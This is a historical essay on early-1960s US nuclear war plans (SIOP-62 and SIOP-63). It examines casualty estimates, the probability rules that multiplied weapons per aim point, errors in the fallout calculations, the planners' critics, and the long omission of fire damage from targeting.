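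The figures for Eastern Europe are much harder to reconcile. In June the Joint Chiefs expected the full force to cause 4,004,000 casualties in six Soviet satellite countries, about two-thirds of them in Poland. They put this at 4 percent of the population, which implies that the six countries had about 100 million people. Ellsberg's figure of roughly 100 million deaths would mean that almost everyone there died.

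More time and more weapons would have raised the June figure. But the SIOP's targets in these countries were military, mainly 166 airfields, and the Joint Chiefs expected only 58,000 casualties in Romania. This is hard to reconcile with near-total extermination within six months. Ellsberg may have misremembered this part of the table, or the table may have covered a larger region than he recalled.

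Acheson had asked about European civilians, but the Joint Chiefs gave him no estimate of deaths from American fallout in Western Europe or in neutral countries. If Ellsberg is right, they had sent the White House that estimate a few weeks earlier. The officers who wrote the June answers may not have seen it, since it was for the president alone, or may have thought they could not reuse it.

Ellsberg's figures of 275 and 325 million are therefore plausible under assumptions different from those used in June. The worldwide total of 600 million depends on his word, and its Eastern European part is doubtful. Without that part, his table would still total about 500 million deaths.

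### What the estimates left out

The June figures omit everyone who would have died after the third day and everyone outside the communist bloc. Ellsberg's table included some deaths from both groups, but he had not asked for the number of injured or for deaths from Soviet retaliation. Ellsberg says the planners also left out fire, which he thinks would have roughly doubled the toll.

Neither estimate accounted for smoke from burning cities. Ellsberg argues in *Omnicide* that smoke from the war planned in the early 1960s would have blocked enough sunlight to starve nearly all of the three billion people then alive. Scientists did not describe this effect until the early 1980s, so even a reviewer with full access to the 1961 plan would almost certainly have missed it.

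The estimates omitted American deaths even though Acheson had asked about them. The Joint Chiefs replied that no recent and generally accepted study existed. They wrote that the 1959 report of the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, the secret staff that also produced Study 2009, would be useful, but that its results were "not available" to them for this purpose. The subcommittee had estimated that 60 million Americans would die within a year. The officers responsible for the war plan therefore could not use the government's own estimate of American deaths, or believed they could not.

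The Joint Chiefs of Staff told McNamara in words, without a numerical estimate, that the United States would suffer many millions of casualties but would survive as an organized nation and "ultimately would prevail." An internal version of the same paper, *Answers to Questions Relative to Berlin Contingency Planning* (1961), adds a sentence saying that the damage to the United States would be "comparable" to the damage to the Soviet Union. The version that went to McNamara does not contain that sentence. Neither version explains the difference, and the sentence may have been dropped simply because the Joint Chiefs had no study to support it. Still, it would have mattered to a president deciding whether to risk a nuclear war over Berlin, since the same paper predicted that the alert force alone would cause casualties among more than a third of the Soviet population.

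That September, Kaysen wrote that planners customarily left out American and allied losses, although they expected at least 16 million casualties in the United States. He also objected that they gave a single set of results when the uncertainties called for a range.

### Who had seen a total before 1961

Documents published by the National Security Archive show that the Net Evaluation Subcommittee had been reporting death tolls to Eisenhower and the National Security Council for years, though Ellsberg's Air Force colleagues believed nobody had calculated them. The subcommittee's 1958 report described an American retaliatory attack on military targets and on every city with more than 25,000 people. The attack would kill 71 million people at once and 196 million within 30 days, out of 952 million in the communist bloc. Fifty million Americans would also die.

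The table below compares these studies with the 1961 figures. It shows the Joint Chiefs' percentages as numbers, calculated from the populations that Unredacted used.

| Estimate | American attack | Counted until | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net Evaluation Subcommittee, 1958 | Retaliation in 1961 | 30 days | 196 million dead in the communist bloc |
| Net Evaluation Subcommittee, 1959 | Retaliation in 1962, with forces on high alert | not given | 96 million dead in the Soviet Union |
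| Ellsberg's account, spring 1961 | General war plans carried out in full | 6 months | 325 million dead in the Soviet Union and China |
| Joint Chiefs, June 1961 | SIOP-62, full force | 72 hours | 221 million casualties in the Soviet Union and China |
| Joint Chiefs, June 1961 | SIOP-62, alert force only | 72 hours | 145 million casualties in the Soviet Union and China |
| Net Evaluation Subcommittee, July 1961 | Retaliation in 1963 after a surprise attack | 1 month | 143 million dead in the Soviet Union and China |

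Kennedy heard the last of these estimates on July 20, 1961. Its total is close to the June figure for the alert force, which makes some sense because the alert force was most of what would have survived a surprise attack. But the total is divided differently between the two countries, so the match may be a coincidence.

The subcommittee's studies described imaginary wars a few years in the future, and none of them estimated casualties for the SIOP itself. Still, anyone who had read them knew that an attack of this kind would kill tens or hundreds of millions of people, but very few people had read them. Study 2009 was even more restricted than the annual reports. The subcommittee's regular members, who included the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission and the head of civil defense, had no part in it. The study estimated that the "optimum mix" attack would cause casualties among more than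 35 percent of the Soviet population and more than 15 percent of the Chinese, so Eisenhower had some idea of the likely casualties when he approved the concept.

Kennedy told those at his briefing to keep the meeting secret, but *Look* magazine mentioned it that November. The National Security Archive thinks this leak was probably why substantially fewer people attended the next year's briefing. The government kept the 1958 estimate secret from the public for more than half a century, according to Truthout's *Briefing the President but Keeping the Public in the Dark*.

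### Wrong numbers and unseen numbers

The Joint Chiefs' quick reply to Komer, if Ellsberg dates it correctly, shows that their staff either had an estimate of total deaths on file or could produce one within a week. But officers who worked on the plans every day had never seen one, so a planner could spend years choosing aim points and weapons without learning how many people the whole plan would kill.

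A casualty estimate can be wrong, for example because it stops counting after three days or ignores fire, or it can be roughly right but never reach the people who could act on it. Correcting a wrong estimate takes a reader who can examine the method, since giving a president the same bad number more often would not improve it. An accurate estimate is useful only if it reaches someone with authority over the plan.

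The two presidents saw large casualty totals, so secrecy can't have been the only reason they left the plan in place. After the 1958 briefing, Eisenhower thought the level of destruction was about right but should go no higher, and he said it would be wrong to require "100 per cent pulverization" of the Soviet Union. Gerard Smith of the State Department heard the same findings and raised questions about morality and excessive destruction. Wider circulation would have produced more readers who shared Smith's concerns, though it might also have produced more who agreed with Eisenhower.

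Eisenhower had also been able to compare alternatives, because Study 2009 weighed three kinds of attack before he chose the mixture. Kennedy's advisers had less to compare in the June 1961 answers. Acheson had asked how the answers would change if American forces concentrated on Soviet nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs replied that this would reduce the effect on Soviet civilians by a "relatively small percentage," but gave no casualty figure. Kaysen's memorandum gave a rough figure for one such attack, a surprise raid by about 41 bombers on 88 aim points, with the weapons bursting in the air to limit fallout. It put Soviet deaths from the first strike at probably not much more than 500,000. The raid was far smaller than anything the Joint Chiefs had considered, and the plan relied on optimistic assumptions about low-level flight and surprise. But it gave the White House a second estimate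 to compare with the 54 percent, and a reason to ask the planners for others.

Kaysen could also see one way the official number was wrong, because he had the footnote saying that the count stopped after 72 hours. An official who heard only the percentage in a briefing could not have known about the cutoff.

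## Overkill: how the planning rules multiplied weapons

The death tolls were high partly because the SIOP-62 planners assigned an average of about three weapons to each aim point. Critics inside the government called the result overkill, meaning destruction beyond what the plan's stated purpose needed. Some of it came from calculation errors, which better arithmetic could fix. The rest came from choices about how certain and how severe the damage had to be, which only someone with authority over the plan could change.

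### From a percentage to a number of weapons

Suppose a planner wants a 75 percent assurance of delivering at least one weapon to its point of release. If each weapon independently has a probability p of getting there, all n weapons fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one arrives with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table lists this probability for an illustrative p of 0.5.

| Weapons assigned | At least one arrives | Gain from the last weapon | Two or more arrive | Average number arriving |
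|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 points | 0% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 75% | 25 points | 25% | 1 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 12.5 points | 50% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 93.8% | 6.3 points | 68.8% | 2 |
| 5 | 96.9% | 3.1 points | 81.3% | 2.5 |

If each weapon has a 50 percent chance of reaching its target and exploding, two weapons give a 75 percent chance of at least one explosion, and five give about 97 percent. Each extra weapon halves the chance of complete failure, so the gains shrink quickly, but it still adds half an explosion on average. With five weapons, an average of 2.5 explode, and at least two explode at the same place about four times out of five.

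Solving the formula for n gives log(1 − A) / log(1 − p), where A is the assurance wanted. Since p appears only in the denominator, a stricter standard raises the number of weapons by the same proportion however reliable each weapon is. Apart from rounding, raising the assurance from 75 to 85 percent requires 37 percent more weapons, and raising it from 75 to 97 percent requires about two and a half times as many.

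Eisenhower had set a minimum of 75 percent, and Strategic Air Command said SIOP-62 averaged 85 percent. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) reports that the planners used a 95 percent standard for targets that directly threatened the continental United States. It also cites evidence from the historian David Alan Rosenberg that the planners sought as much as 97 percent for the first 200 aim points.

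The first column below gives the average delivery odds that Kaysen listed in an annex to *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*. The other columns follow from the formula.

| Type of weapon carrier | Chance of delivery | Weapons for 75% | Weapons for 85% | Weapons for 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-weather aircraft | 63.1% | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Missiles | 52.3% | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Aircraft that needed good weather | 35.5% | 4 | 5 | 8 |
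| All SIOP weapons | 56.8% | 2 | 3 | 5 |

If the planners had spread their 3,423 weapons evenly, each of the 1,077 aim points would have had about a 93 percent chance of at least one weapon arriving. Kaysen put the actual average at 87 percent, which suggests that the planners put many weapons on some aim points and only one or two on others. One target, whose name censors deleted, was assigned three missiles (a Jupiter, an Atlas and a Titan) and three B-52 bombers. At Kaysen's average arrival rates, and counting one weapon per bomber, there was a 99.5 percent chance that at least one of the six would arrive, and about 3.5 would have arrived on average.

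### Estimating the odds for each flight

The planners calculated p for a missile by multiplying the estimated chances that it would be ready, launch, fly correctly and have its warhead explode, and then allowing for enemy defenses. Slightly lower estimates at each step could add another weapon to an aim point.

The services argued over these estimates while preparing SIOP-63, and SAC's representative usually wanted the more pessimistic one. For SIOP-62, the planners had deducted 1 percent for every 100 nautical miles a bomber flew over unknown defenses, and another 1 percent for every 100 miles flown at low altitude, to cover unknown flight hazards. Strategic Air Command recorded that Power halved the first deduction and dropped the second, although his own command's representative wanted to keep both.

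Suppose a bomber would have a 60 percent chance of arriving if it did not have to fly 1,000 miles at low level over unknown defenses. The old deductions for that flight lower the chance to about 49 percent, and the new ones lower it to 57 percent. To be 90 percent sure that at least one bomber arrives, planners would need four under the old rules and three under the new.

Power kept the allowance for weather and darkness. Some aircraft could bomb only by sight, so the planners averaged these aircraft's chances in good and bad conditions. The Atlantic and Pacific commanders thought this factor was invalid. Power replied that it was better to err on the side of pessimism, and the Joint Chiefs' new guidance required him to use the factor.

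Neither side's position dealt with a deeper problem. Bad weather affects every aircraft over a target at once. Suppose that five such aircraft each have a 70 percent chance of reaching the target in clear daylight and no chance otherwise, and that they have clear daylight half the time. Putting their average chance of 35 percent into the formula gives an assurance of 88 percent. The true figure is just under 50 percent, because in darkness or bad weather all five fail together. In clear daylight, 3.5 of them arrive on average. Adding more of these aircraft would increase the destruction in good weather without helping in bad weather. The planners' practice of mixing different types of aircraft and missiles on one target was a sensible partial remedy.

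### The mistake in the fallout calculation

The Joint Chiefs limited the radiation that the attack could deposit at selected points in friendly, neutral and satellite countries near the Soviet Union and China. To check SIOP-62 against these limits, the planners assumed that only the largest weapon assigned to each aim point would explode there.

When the planners calculated fallout, they counted only one explosion per aim point, which contradicted the rest of their work. In the example with five weapons, the assurance formula implies that 2.5 arrive on average, but the fallout calculation would have counted one. Across the whole plan, about 1,940 explosions were expected, 80 percent more than one for each aim point. Choosing the largest weapon offset part of the error, but probably not all of it. The planners also left out all Soviet explosions and American weapons outside the SIOP, although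 fallout from all of these would have reached people in neutral countries.

Power did not defend the method, and he, the three services and the Atlantic and Pacific commanders agreed that radiation doses to friendly peoples needed more research. In December 1960, Burke told his senior officers in *Memorandum From Burke to Flag and General Officers* that the planners had juggled the plan several times to get within the limits, and that the whole problem urgently needed attention. The planners met the limits partly by setting many weapons to explode in the air, which produces less local fallout than a ground burst.

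Sources disagree about whether SIOP-62 exceeded the dosage limits. Burr wrote that it did, quoting the words "dosage limits set by JCS" from SAC's history of that plan. But the same words appear in SAC's history of SIOP-63, in a passage about SIOP-63. That history also reports that SIOP-62 had stayed within the limits, so Burr may have attributed the finding to the wrong plan. Still, the test that SIOP-62 passed counted too few explosions, so the plan could easily have exceeded the limits in a real war.

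For SIOP-63 the Joint Chiefs told the planners to add up the fallout from successive weapons. The planners then found they could not meet the limits everywhere. They reduced the size of weapons, raised the height of explosions as far as they could and looked into canceling some strikes, but under some conditions the doses were still too high. Their calculations also continued to ignore Soviet explosions near the monitoring points.

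The Joint Chiefs approved the plan anyway in June 1962. They asked Power to keep looking for alternatives and had the Joint Staff re-examine the fallout limits. The planners had corrected the largest mistake, so the remaining excess was a matter of policy. Burr suggests that the limits conflicted with the damage standards and that the damage standards took priority.

### How much damage was enough

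Besides requiring that a weapon reach its release point, the planners set extremely demanding rules for how badly it had to damage the target. *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr 2004) quotes from a full copy of Burke's memorandum, in which he compared these rules with the damage at Hiroshima. Some facilities there had stopped working completely and were never repaired, yet their damage would not have met the SIOP-62 standard. Burke had also seen photographs of what the planners called "moderate" damage, and he thought it looked pretty severe.

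Under these rules, a Russian city the size of Nagasaki would have received three 80-kiloton weapons, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plans A "Hazard to Ourselves"* (2004). The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 had a yield of about 22 kilotons. The three weapons together had about eleven times that yield, and even if only one arrived, it would have had more than three and a half times the yield of the Nagasaki bomb.

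A commander may have reasons to want a factory flattened even when stopping its machines would be enough, so a strict damage rule isn't in itself a miscalculation. But the planners made the rule stricter than it looked by counting only blast, not fire or radiation. On November 23, 1960, Gates's military assistant wrote to Power that this had perhaps raised weapons requirements "unrealistically."

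In February 1957, before Gates heard of the problem, John Morse, an aide to the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, described a Pentagon study on the side effects that planners tended to overlook. The study concluded that smaller weapons could achieve the desired destruction if planners counted all the weapons' effects. According to Morse, the Pentagon "rigorously suppressed" the study and destroyed every copy. If this single account is right, then more than three years before the first SIOP, the Pentagon withheld an analysis that could have reduced overkill.

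### The critics of 1960 and 1961

Kistiakowsky spent November 3 to 5, 1960, in Omaha with two colleagues. He judged SIOP-62 the best plan anyone could expect in the circumstances, but he told Eisenhower that its damage rules led to "unnecessary and undesirable overkill." He also asked why the planners committed the follow-on forces to the initial attack when the alert force alone would do so much damage.

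Kistiakowsky was unimpressed by the planners' claims of objectivity, which emphasized their computers and a point system for valuing targets. In his account, so many steps depended on judgment that the points hardly mattered. In two important parts of the work, the staff ran the calculation on a machine and then redid it by judgment.

Kistiakowsky thought this had no grave consequences while the planners could assume a large force. He saw a danger in planning for the smaller force that might survive a surprise attack. If the planners assigned weapons inefficiently, their calculations would give "evidence" that the United States had too few. Overkill could therefore lead to demands for more bombers and missiles.

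Eisenhower, who had eight weeks left in office, heard these findings on November 25, the day Kistiakowsky turned in his report. He told his naval aide that the briefing "frightened the devil out of me," according to Burr, and wondered whether SAC should strike each target once instead of ten times. Gates and the Joint Chiefs approved the plan a week later.

Burke, who was at the approval meeting, reported that those present approved SIOP-62 on the strength of Power's presentation, without studying the plan, and that the target list was not available. He thought the work naval officers had done on the plan in Omaha was enough to justify approval, provided that the Joint Chiefs revised the rules for the next one.

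He wanted many revisions, including rules that would destroy a target once instead of several times. Everyone except the Air Force officers seemed to agree that the assurance standards were probably too high. At the highest levels of assurance, he wrote, planners reached "the flat part of the curve," the shrinking gain shown in the first table above. He also complained that the planners had combined two incompatible point systems, one for military targets and one for cities, into a third with "no real mathematical validity."

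Burke, as a critic, had a stake in the outcome. He noted himself that the size of the target list would largely determine future force levels and affect which weapons the country bought. But he didn't exaggerate the problem with the assurance standard, which he called "not a fatal defect" in a first plan.

The Army, the Navy and the Atlantic and Pacific commanders made similar complaints to the Joint Chiefs in early 1961, arguing that planners could use fewer weapons if they counted all the effects of a nuclear explosion. That June, the Atlantic commander's representative in Omaha proposed a reserve force, the smallest target list that would meet the policy, and an allowance for weapons whose effects overlapped between aim points. He wanted to neutralize enemy strengths rather than destroy them completely. The Pacific commander's representative objected that the planners began with the weapons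 they had and found a use for all of them. That method can't show that a force is larger than necessary.

According to the National Security Archive, Army and Navy leaders feared that fallout could be "a hazard to ourselves as well as our enemy." General David Shoup, commandant of the Marine Corps, objected to the plan's single list of communist countries to attack, which did not distinguish those at war with the United States from those that were not. Changing the delivery odds would not have met his objection, which was to the purpose of the attack.

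Power accepted that experience might justify changes to some planning factors, but in February 1961 he told the Joint Chiefs that the existing guidance was good enough for the next plan. He repeated this in June, and in July he offered to start work under the old rules if new ones had not arrived by August 1. He thought Kistiakowsky's conclusions showed that the science adviser did not fully know the planners' procedures. Unfamiliarity with the procedures can't fully explain those conclusions, because the Atlantic commander's representative, who worked with Power's staff, essentially agreed with Kistiakowsky's report. Strategic Air Command mentions this agreement only in a footnote.

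Admiral Roy Johnson, who became Power's deputy in January 1962, gave a harsher explanation. In a 1980 remark that Burr quotes, he said SAC's officers were never satisfied with killing a target once, because overkill built up SAC's prestige and created a need for more forces and a larger budget. Johnson was a naval officer recalling events almost twenty years later, and his remark doesn't show what Power himself intended.

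### The case for high assurance

The planners had good reasons to doubt that a single weapon would destroy its target. The early missiles had flown too few times for anyone to know how reliable they were, and bombers had to get through heavy air defenses. Even Burke considered it reasonable, given the scarce missile data, to back up each missile with a weapon carried by an aircraft.

SIOP-62 also made no explicit allowance for weapons destroyed at their bases. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Kennedy that the planners had dealt with this by assigning each target weapons from different places. If a surprise attack destroyed half the force on the ground, each weapon's chance of success at the illustrative aim point would fall from 50 to 25 percent, and the assurance from all five weapons would fall from 97 to 76 percent, barely above Eisenhower's minimum. A standard that looks absurd for a preemptive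 attack can therefore be reasonable for retaliation.

Above all, a surviving Soviet base could be used to kill many Americans. Kaysen, who wanted a much smaller US attack, estimated that a few megatons on American cities could kill between 5 and 13 million people. With that many lives at stake, an extra 3 percent chance of destroying a bomber base might be worth another weapon.

Phil Walton, a retired officer who worked on SAC's war-plan computers in the 1970s, still held this view in a comment under the Unredacted post. He called overkill a term for people who knew little about nuclear planning, and argued that planners had to assign several weapons to a valuable target because alert rates for bombers and early missiles were low.

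These arguments are strongest for Soviet bombers and missiles that were still on the ground. They are much weaker for factories and cities, which could not launch an attack. They also fail once the bombers have taken off, because hitting an empty runway with a second weapon would not save any lives. In the Kennedy briefing, the Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledged that they expected part of the Soviet force to strike the United States under any circumstances, and that it was not clear that putting more weight on military targets would make much difference. By their own account, then, SIOP-62 was already near the point where additional weapons would achieve little more.

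### Kaysen's small raid

Planners usually made up for poor delivery odds by sending more bombers. Kaysen's alternative of September 1961 relied on surprise to improve the odds. He thought a large attack would almost certainly give the Soviet Union enough warning to launch some of its weapons, but a small one might not.

Kaysen started with the 88 targets that posed the most direct threat to the United States, which were 46 home bases for bombers, 26 staging bases where they could refuel and fly on, and 16 aim points at up to eight missile sites. Strikes on the staging bases could wait an hour, which left 62 targets for the first wave. About a third of those were close enough to another target for one bomber to hit both within twenty minutes, so 41 bombers had to reach their targets. Kaysen allowed for losing a quarter of the bombers on the way, which raised the number needed to 55.

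The bombers would spread out, cross the Soviet border at low altitude and drop their first bombs within fifteen minutes of one another. Most of the American force would stay in reserve. The United States would tell Khrushchev that it was attacking only military targets and would keep sparing his cities if he spared American ones.

Kaysen called his loss rate "quite arbitrary," and it left out any losses to Soviet air defenses. Fifty-five bombers were also too few to cover 41 routes reliably. Fourteen routes could have two bombers, and the other 27 would have one. If each bomber had an independent 75 percent chance of arriving, seven or eight routes would on average have no bomber at all, and the bases on them would have time to react. The planners' heavy assignments were meant to prevent this. Commanders could have sent more bombers, but a bigger raid was easier to detect.

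Kaysen expected a wide range of outcomes from the raid. He asked for detailed studies and exercises, and drafted a request for the Joint Chiefs to develop alternatives. The draft called for a progress report by September 25, according to a staff summary of *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* sent to General Taylor. Kaysen argued for the raid because, if fighting over Berlin escalated, the president might have to choose between a risky small attack and SIOP-62, which Kaysen thought was worse.

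Eight days after Kaysen finished, Kennedy's briefers told the president that limiting the SIOP to military targets had "little practical meaning as a humanitarian measure," because fallout and strikes near cities would still cause many millions of casualties. That was true of an attack on about 800 military aim points, many of them hit by several weapons, but Kaysen expected his smaller first strike on military targets to kill fewer than a million people. The briefers treated the size of the attack as fixed, an assumption Kaysen had questioned.

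### What SIOP-63 changed and what it kept

SIOP-63, which took effect in August 1962, gave the president a real choice of targets. In SIOP-62 the options had mainly determined how much of the force was ready to go. The new guidance divided the work into three tasks:

- Task I: destroy the Soviet bloc's nuclear forces, while keeping harm to people and industry low.
- Task II: destroy other military forces outside major cities.
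- Task III: attack military forces in cities, along with critical industry and government controls.

The planners combined these tasks into five attack options. Two were preemptive, for use if intelligence showed that an attack was coming. One covered Task I alone, and the other covered Tasks I and II. The other three options were for use after warning of an attack already under way, and the largest included all three tasks. In any option, the president could spare China or individual satellite countries.

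These changes partly answered Shoup's and Kaysen's objections. But if options needed the same weapons, the planners were to favor the largest option. General Lemnitzer doubted that anyone would ever use the option of retaliating against nuclear forces alone, and the planners gave it the lowest priority. The plan had only a limited reserve. SAC's historians warned that an attack would probably degrade or destroy the communications a president would need to choose between options.

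SIOP-63 tightened the rules that multiplied weapons. It required a damage expectancy of 90 percent against nuclear forces, meaning a 90 percent chance of severe damage after allowing for everything that could go wrong, which now included losses at the bases. The Atlantic and Pacific commanders' representatives wanted to count those losses only when assessing the finished plan, because a computer could then calculate their effects more accurately. Power had the planners count them while assigning weapons, which raised the number needed for each target.

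Planning for the worst case can cause considerable overkill when conditions are better. Suppose a weapon has an 80 percent chance of surviving until launch, a 50 percent chance of arriving if launched, and a 90 percent chance of destroying its target if it arrives. Its overall chance is 36 percent, so the planner needs six weapons for a damage expectancy of at least 90 percent. If no enemy attack hits the bases first, an average of three weapons arrive at a target that one would have a 90 percent chance of destroying.

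The total number of weapons did not fall. SIOP-63 started with 3,419 weapons, not counting those of NATO forces that coordinated their strikes with it, and the staff expected 3,711 by December 1962. Burr reports that the planners assigned about 80 weapons to greater Moscow.

The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union* (2018) describes the Joint Staff's June 1964 review of the guidance for SIOP-64. By then, the damage expectancy had risen to 95 percent for the most important nuclear targets and was 90 percent for other targets. Going from 90 to 95 percent takes about 30 percent more weapons, before rounding to whole weapons, regardless of their reliability. The guidance capped damage expectancy at 95 percent for most aim points but exempted the highest-priority targets.

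The reviewers recognized diminishing returns when the numbers were extreme. They calculated that killing 30 percent of China's population, or 212 million people, would take an "exorbitant" effort, because most Chinese lived in the countryside and each weapon used beyond the 30 largest cities would kill far fewer people. They therefore proposed attacking 30 Chinese cities instead of 50. They proposed a smaller change to the damage standards. They acknowledged that requiring high percentages of damage might not be an economical use of weapons, much as Burke had written in 1960, but recommended only more specific instructions.

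## Fire damage: an omission that lasted decades

In late 1960 Gates, Burke and Kistiakowsky all objected that the SIOP-62 damage rules counted only blast. More than forty years later, American war planners still did not count fire damage. Lynn Eden, a historian at Stanford, wrote the fullest account of this omission, *Whole World on Fire* (2004), and summarized it in the American Physical Society's *Physics & Society* (2005).

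### Blast and heat

A nuclear explosion sends out a wave of compressed air that crushes and topples buildings. Engineers measure the wave by its overpressure, the rise above normal air pressure in pounds per square inch (psi). A wood-frame house collapses at about 5 psi. The explosion also gives off an intense flash of light and heat, which sets fire to flammable material in its path. *A Review of the Physics of Large Urban Fires* (Brode and Small, 1986) puts the flash at roughly a third of the weapon's total energy.

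As a nuclear weapon's yield increases, the range of its heat grows faster than the range of its blast. The physicist Theodore Postol explained why in *Possible Fatalities from Superfires Following Nuclear Attacks in or Near Urban Areas* (1986). Blast energy fills a volume, so the distance at which it reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of yield. Heat spreads over the surface of an expanding sphere, so the distance at which it delivers a given dose grows with the square root. The table applies these two rules, starting from the Hiroshima bomb.

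| Yield | Range of a given blast pressure | Range of a given dose of heat |
|---|---|---|
| 15 kilotons (Hiroshima) | 1 | 1 |
| 100 kilotons | 1.9 times as far | 2.6 times as far |
| 300 kilotons | 2.7 times as far | 4.5 times as far |
| 1,000 kilotons | 4.1 times as far | 8.2 times as far |

The real advantage of heat is smaller, because air absorbs and scatters light, especially in haze. Large weapons also release their heat more slowly, so igniting the same material takes more heat. Newspaper catches fire at about 6 calories per square centimeter from a 35-kiloton explosion and at about 8 from a 1,400-kiloton one.

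The flash starts fires across a city at once, and the blast adds more by breaking gas lines, overturning stoves and shorting electrical wires. If enough fires burn together, they can form a mass fire, or firestorm. Hot air rises from the whole burning area, and cooler air rushes in along the ground to replace it. This wind fans the flames, which heat more air and strengthen the wind. Postol cited calculations that in a mass fire 15 miles across, the air at ground level would on average be hotter than boiling water, even in a lightly built city. Winds would average 35 to 40 miles per hour in such a city and close to 60 in a dense one, and streets could channel them to hurricane force.

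The great fires of London and Chicago advanced along a front, so most people could get out of the way. In a mass fire there is almost nowhere to go, and people in basements can die from carbon monoxide or from the heat of the rubble above them. The mass fire at Hiroshima burned out 4.4 square miles within hours.

### A 300-kiloton explosion over the Pentagon

*City on Fire* (Eden 2004), a magazine article drawn from Eden's book, describes a hypothetical 300-kiloton weapon exploding 1,500 feet above the Pentagon on a clear day. At a shopping and office complex seven-tenths of a mile away, the overpressure would be 36 psi, about the same as directly beneath the Hiroshima bomb. *Brighter Than a Thousand Suns*, by Lefkowitz, reprints Eden's description of the fire. At the airport, 1.6 miles away, the flash would be more than 3,000 times as bright as a desert sun at noon, and the insides of parked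 aircraft would burst into flames. Within tens of minutes, a mass fire would cover everything within 3.5 to 4.6 miles of the Pentagon, an area of 40 to 65 square miles including Capitol Hill.

Peter Zimmerman, a physicist at King's College London, thought the comparison understated blast damage. His review in *Physics Today*, *Whole World on Fire* (2005), misstated the size and height of Eden's explosion. He apologized in a later letter, *Book Review on Fire* (2005), but kept his main objection that a planner who wanted to knock down as much of a city as possible would explode the weapon much higher. At about 5,000 feet for this yield, the shock wave reflected from the ground strengthens the original one. Harold Brode, a physicist who had studied nuclear blast for decades, replied in a letter under the same title (2005) that 1,500 feet was reasonable because the target, the Pentagon, has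 important offices underground. A burst at that height would subject the building to about 140 psi.

The fire would still cover more area than the blast damage if the burst height favored blast. Postol's figures put the 5 psi line for a one-megaton explosion at such a height at 4 miles. By the cube-root rule, the line for 300 kilotons is at 2.7 miles and encloses about 22 square miles. The fire Eden describes would cover roughly two to three times that area.

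This gap is smaller than the one in Eden's general estimate, in which fire damage reaches two to five times as far as blast damage and so would cover 4 to 25 times the area. The difference probably comes from the choice of target. A reinforced concrete building withstands more pressure than a wooden house, so a weapon has to explode closer to destroy it by blast, but its contents still burn.

### What fire does to the estimates

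To estimate deaths, government agencies assumed that each level of overpressure would kill the same share of people as it had at Hiroshima. The Hiroshima rates included deaths from the fire. But because the agencies tied those deaths to overpressure, their estimates for bigger weapons extended the range of fire deaths only as much as the range of the blast.

Postol recalculated the deaths from 100 one-megaton weapons on 100 American urban centers. *Nuclear attack would set off hurricanes of fire* (Rossiter, 1985) reported that the standard method gave 14 to 15 million dead, while counting fire gave 36 to 56 million. The Los Angeles Times' *'Superfires' After Nuclear Attack Could Double Toll* reported that the number of injured fell from 22 or 23 million to between 3 and 11 million, since many of those injured by blast would burn to death. Postol also found that a very limited attack on industry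 might kill two to three times as many people as the government predicted for an attack aimed at the population. A president who chose a limited option based on a blast estimate could therefore badly underestimate how many people it would kill.

Ellsberg relied on Eden's work for his claim about fire deaths. She found the same omission in a much later estimate. During the 2002 crisis between India and Pakistan, American intelligence analysts calculated that a nuclear war there would kill 12 million people, but they counted only deaths from blast.

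Counting fire could have reduced the number of weapons needed in two ways. If each explosion destroyed a larger area, planners could have covered more installations with one aim point. They could also have assigned fewer weapons to some aim points. Suppose a weapon has a 50 percent chance of reaching its target and, if it does, a 60 percent chance of destroying it by blast alone. Its overall chance is 30 percent, so a damage expectancy of 90 percent takes seven weapons. If fire raises the chance of destruction on arrival to 90 percent, four are enough. Even if every weapon that arrived were certain to destroy its target, planners would still need four, because each has only a 50 percent chance of arriving.

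How many fewer warheads planners would have needed if they had counted fire damage also depended on the target. Fire does little damage to a runway or a buried missile silo but a great deal to factories, government offices and military headquarters in cities, and many of the SIOP-62 aim points were in or near cities. Eden considers the underestimate an important part of why the two superpowers built tens of thousands of warheads. Her summary gives no figure for how many fewer they would have needed, and the odds of delivery and the required levels of damage also raised the total.

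### How planners came to count only blast

The focus on blast was older than the atomic bomb. Before the Second World War, American air planners wanted to destroy particular installations with high explosives, so their analysts studied what blast did to structures. The United States later firebombed dozens of Japanese cities, but the analysts were still mainly interested in blast. Brode noted that the official survey teams at Hiroshima and Nagasaki recorded the fire damage in detail, but in several places expressed annoyance that it made the blast damage harder to assess.

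By the early 1950s Air Force intelligence had turned this work into the Vulnerability Number system, which rated targets by how well they withstood blast. Planners could use a target's rating to predict the damage from a given weapon at a given distance. The system, later called VNTK, became the main tool for predicting damage in nuclear targeting, but there was no equivalent system for fire damage.

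Nuclear tests widened the gap. For a March 1953 test in Nevada, engineers built a highly fire-resistant wooden house that became famous from photographs of the blast tearing it apart. Postol listed the precautions for such houses: white paint, reflective window coverings, metal blinds, asbestos shingles and no gas or electricity. John Lewis, who worked on weapons-effects tests from 1951, recalled in another of the *Physics Today* letters (2005) that his colleagues ran their ignition experiments separately so that the effects would not interact. These practices made sense for measuring blast. But as data from fireproofed test structures replaced the data from Japan, fire damage was overlooked, and nobody ran a large fire experiment as part of a nuclear test.

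Many people knew that big bombs would burn cities. Zimmerman pointed out that the physicist Hans Bethe had published maps in *Scientific American* in 1950 comparing the effects of a 10-kiloton and a 10-megaton explosion. Two years later, a Top Secret RAND study expected a firestorm out to four miles from a five-megaton bomb, and officials up to President Truman were briefed on it. Burr collected this study along with documents showing how strongly officials outside the Air Force focused on blast. In 1957 Gerard Smith of the State Department, who had no weapons budget to defend, described an attack on the Soviet Union to his chief by calculating the overpressure across the country. A briefing for another senior diplomat that month mentioned ignition but called blast the "primary destruction agent."

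The Army, the Navy and the Atlantic and Pacific commanders asked for fire and radiation to count toward damage. A few months later, in a June 1961 study of damage criteria, the target planning staff concluded that firestorms "may or may not occur." As evidence, it said that the Nagasaki bomb had not caused one.

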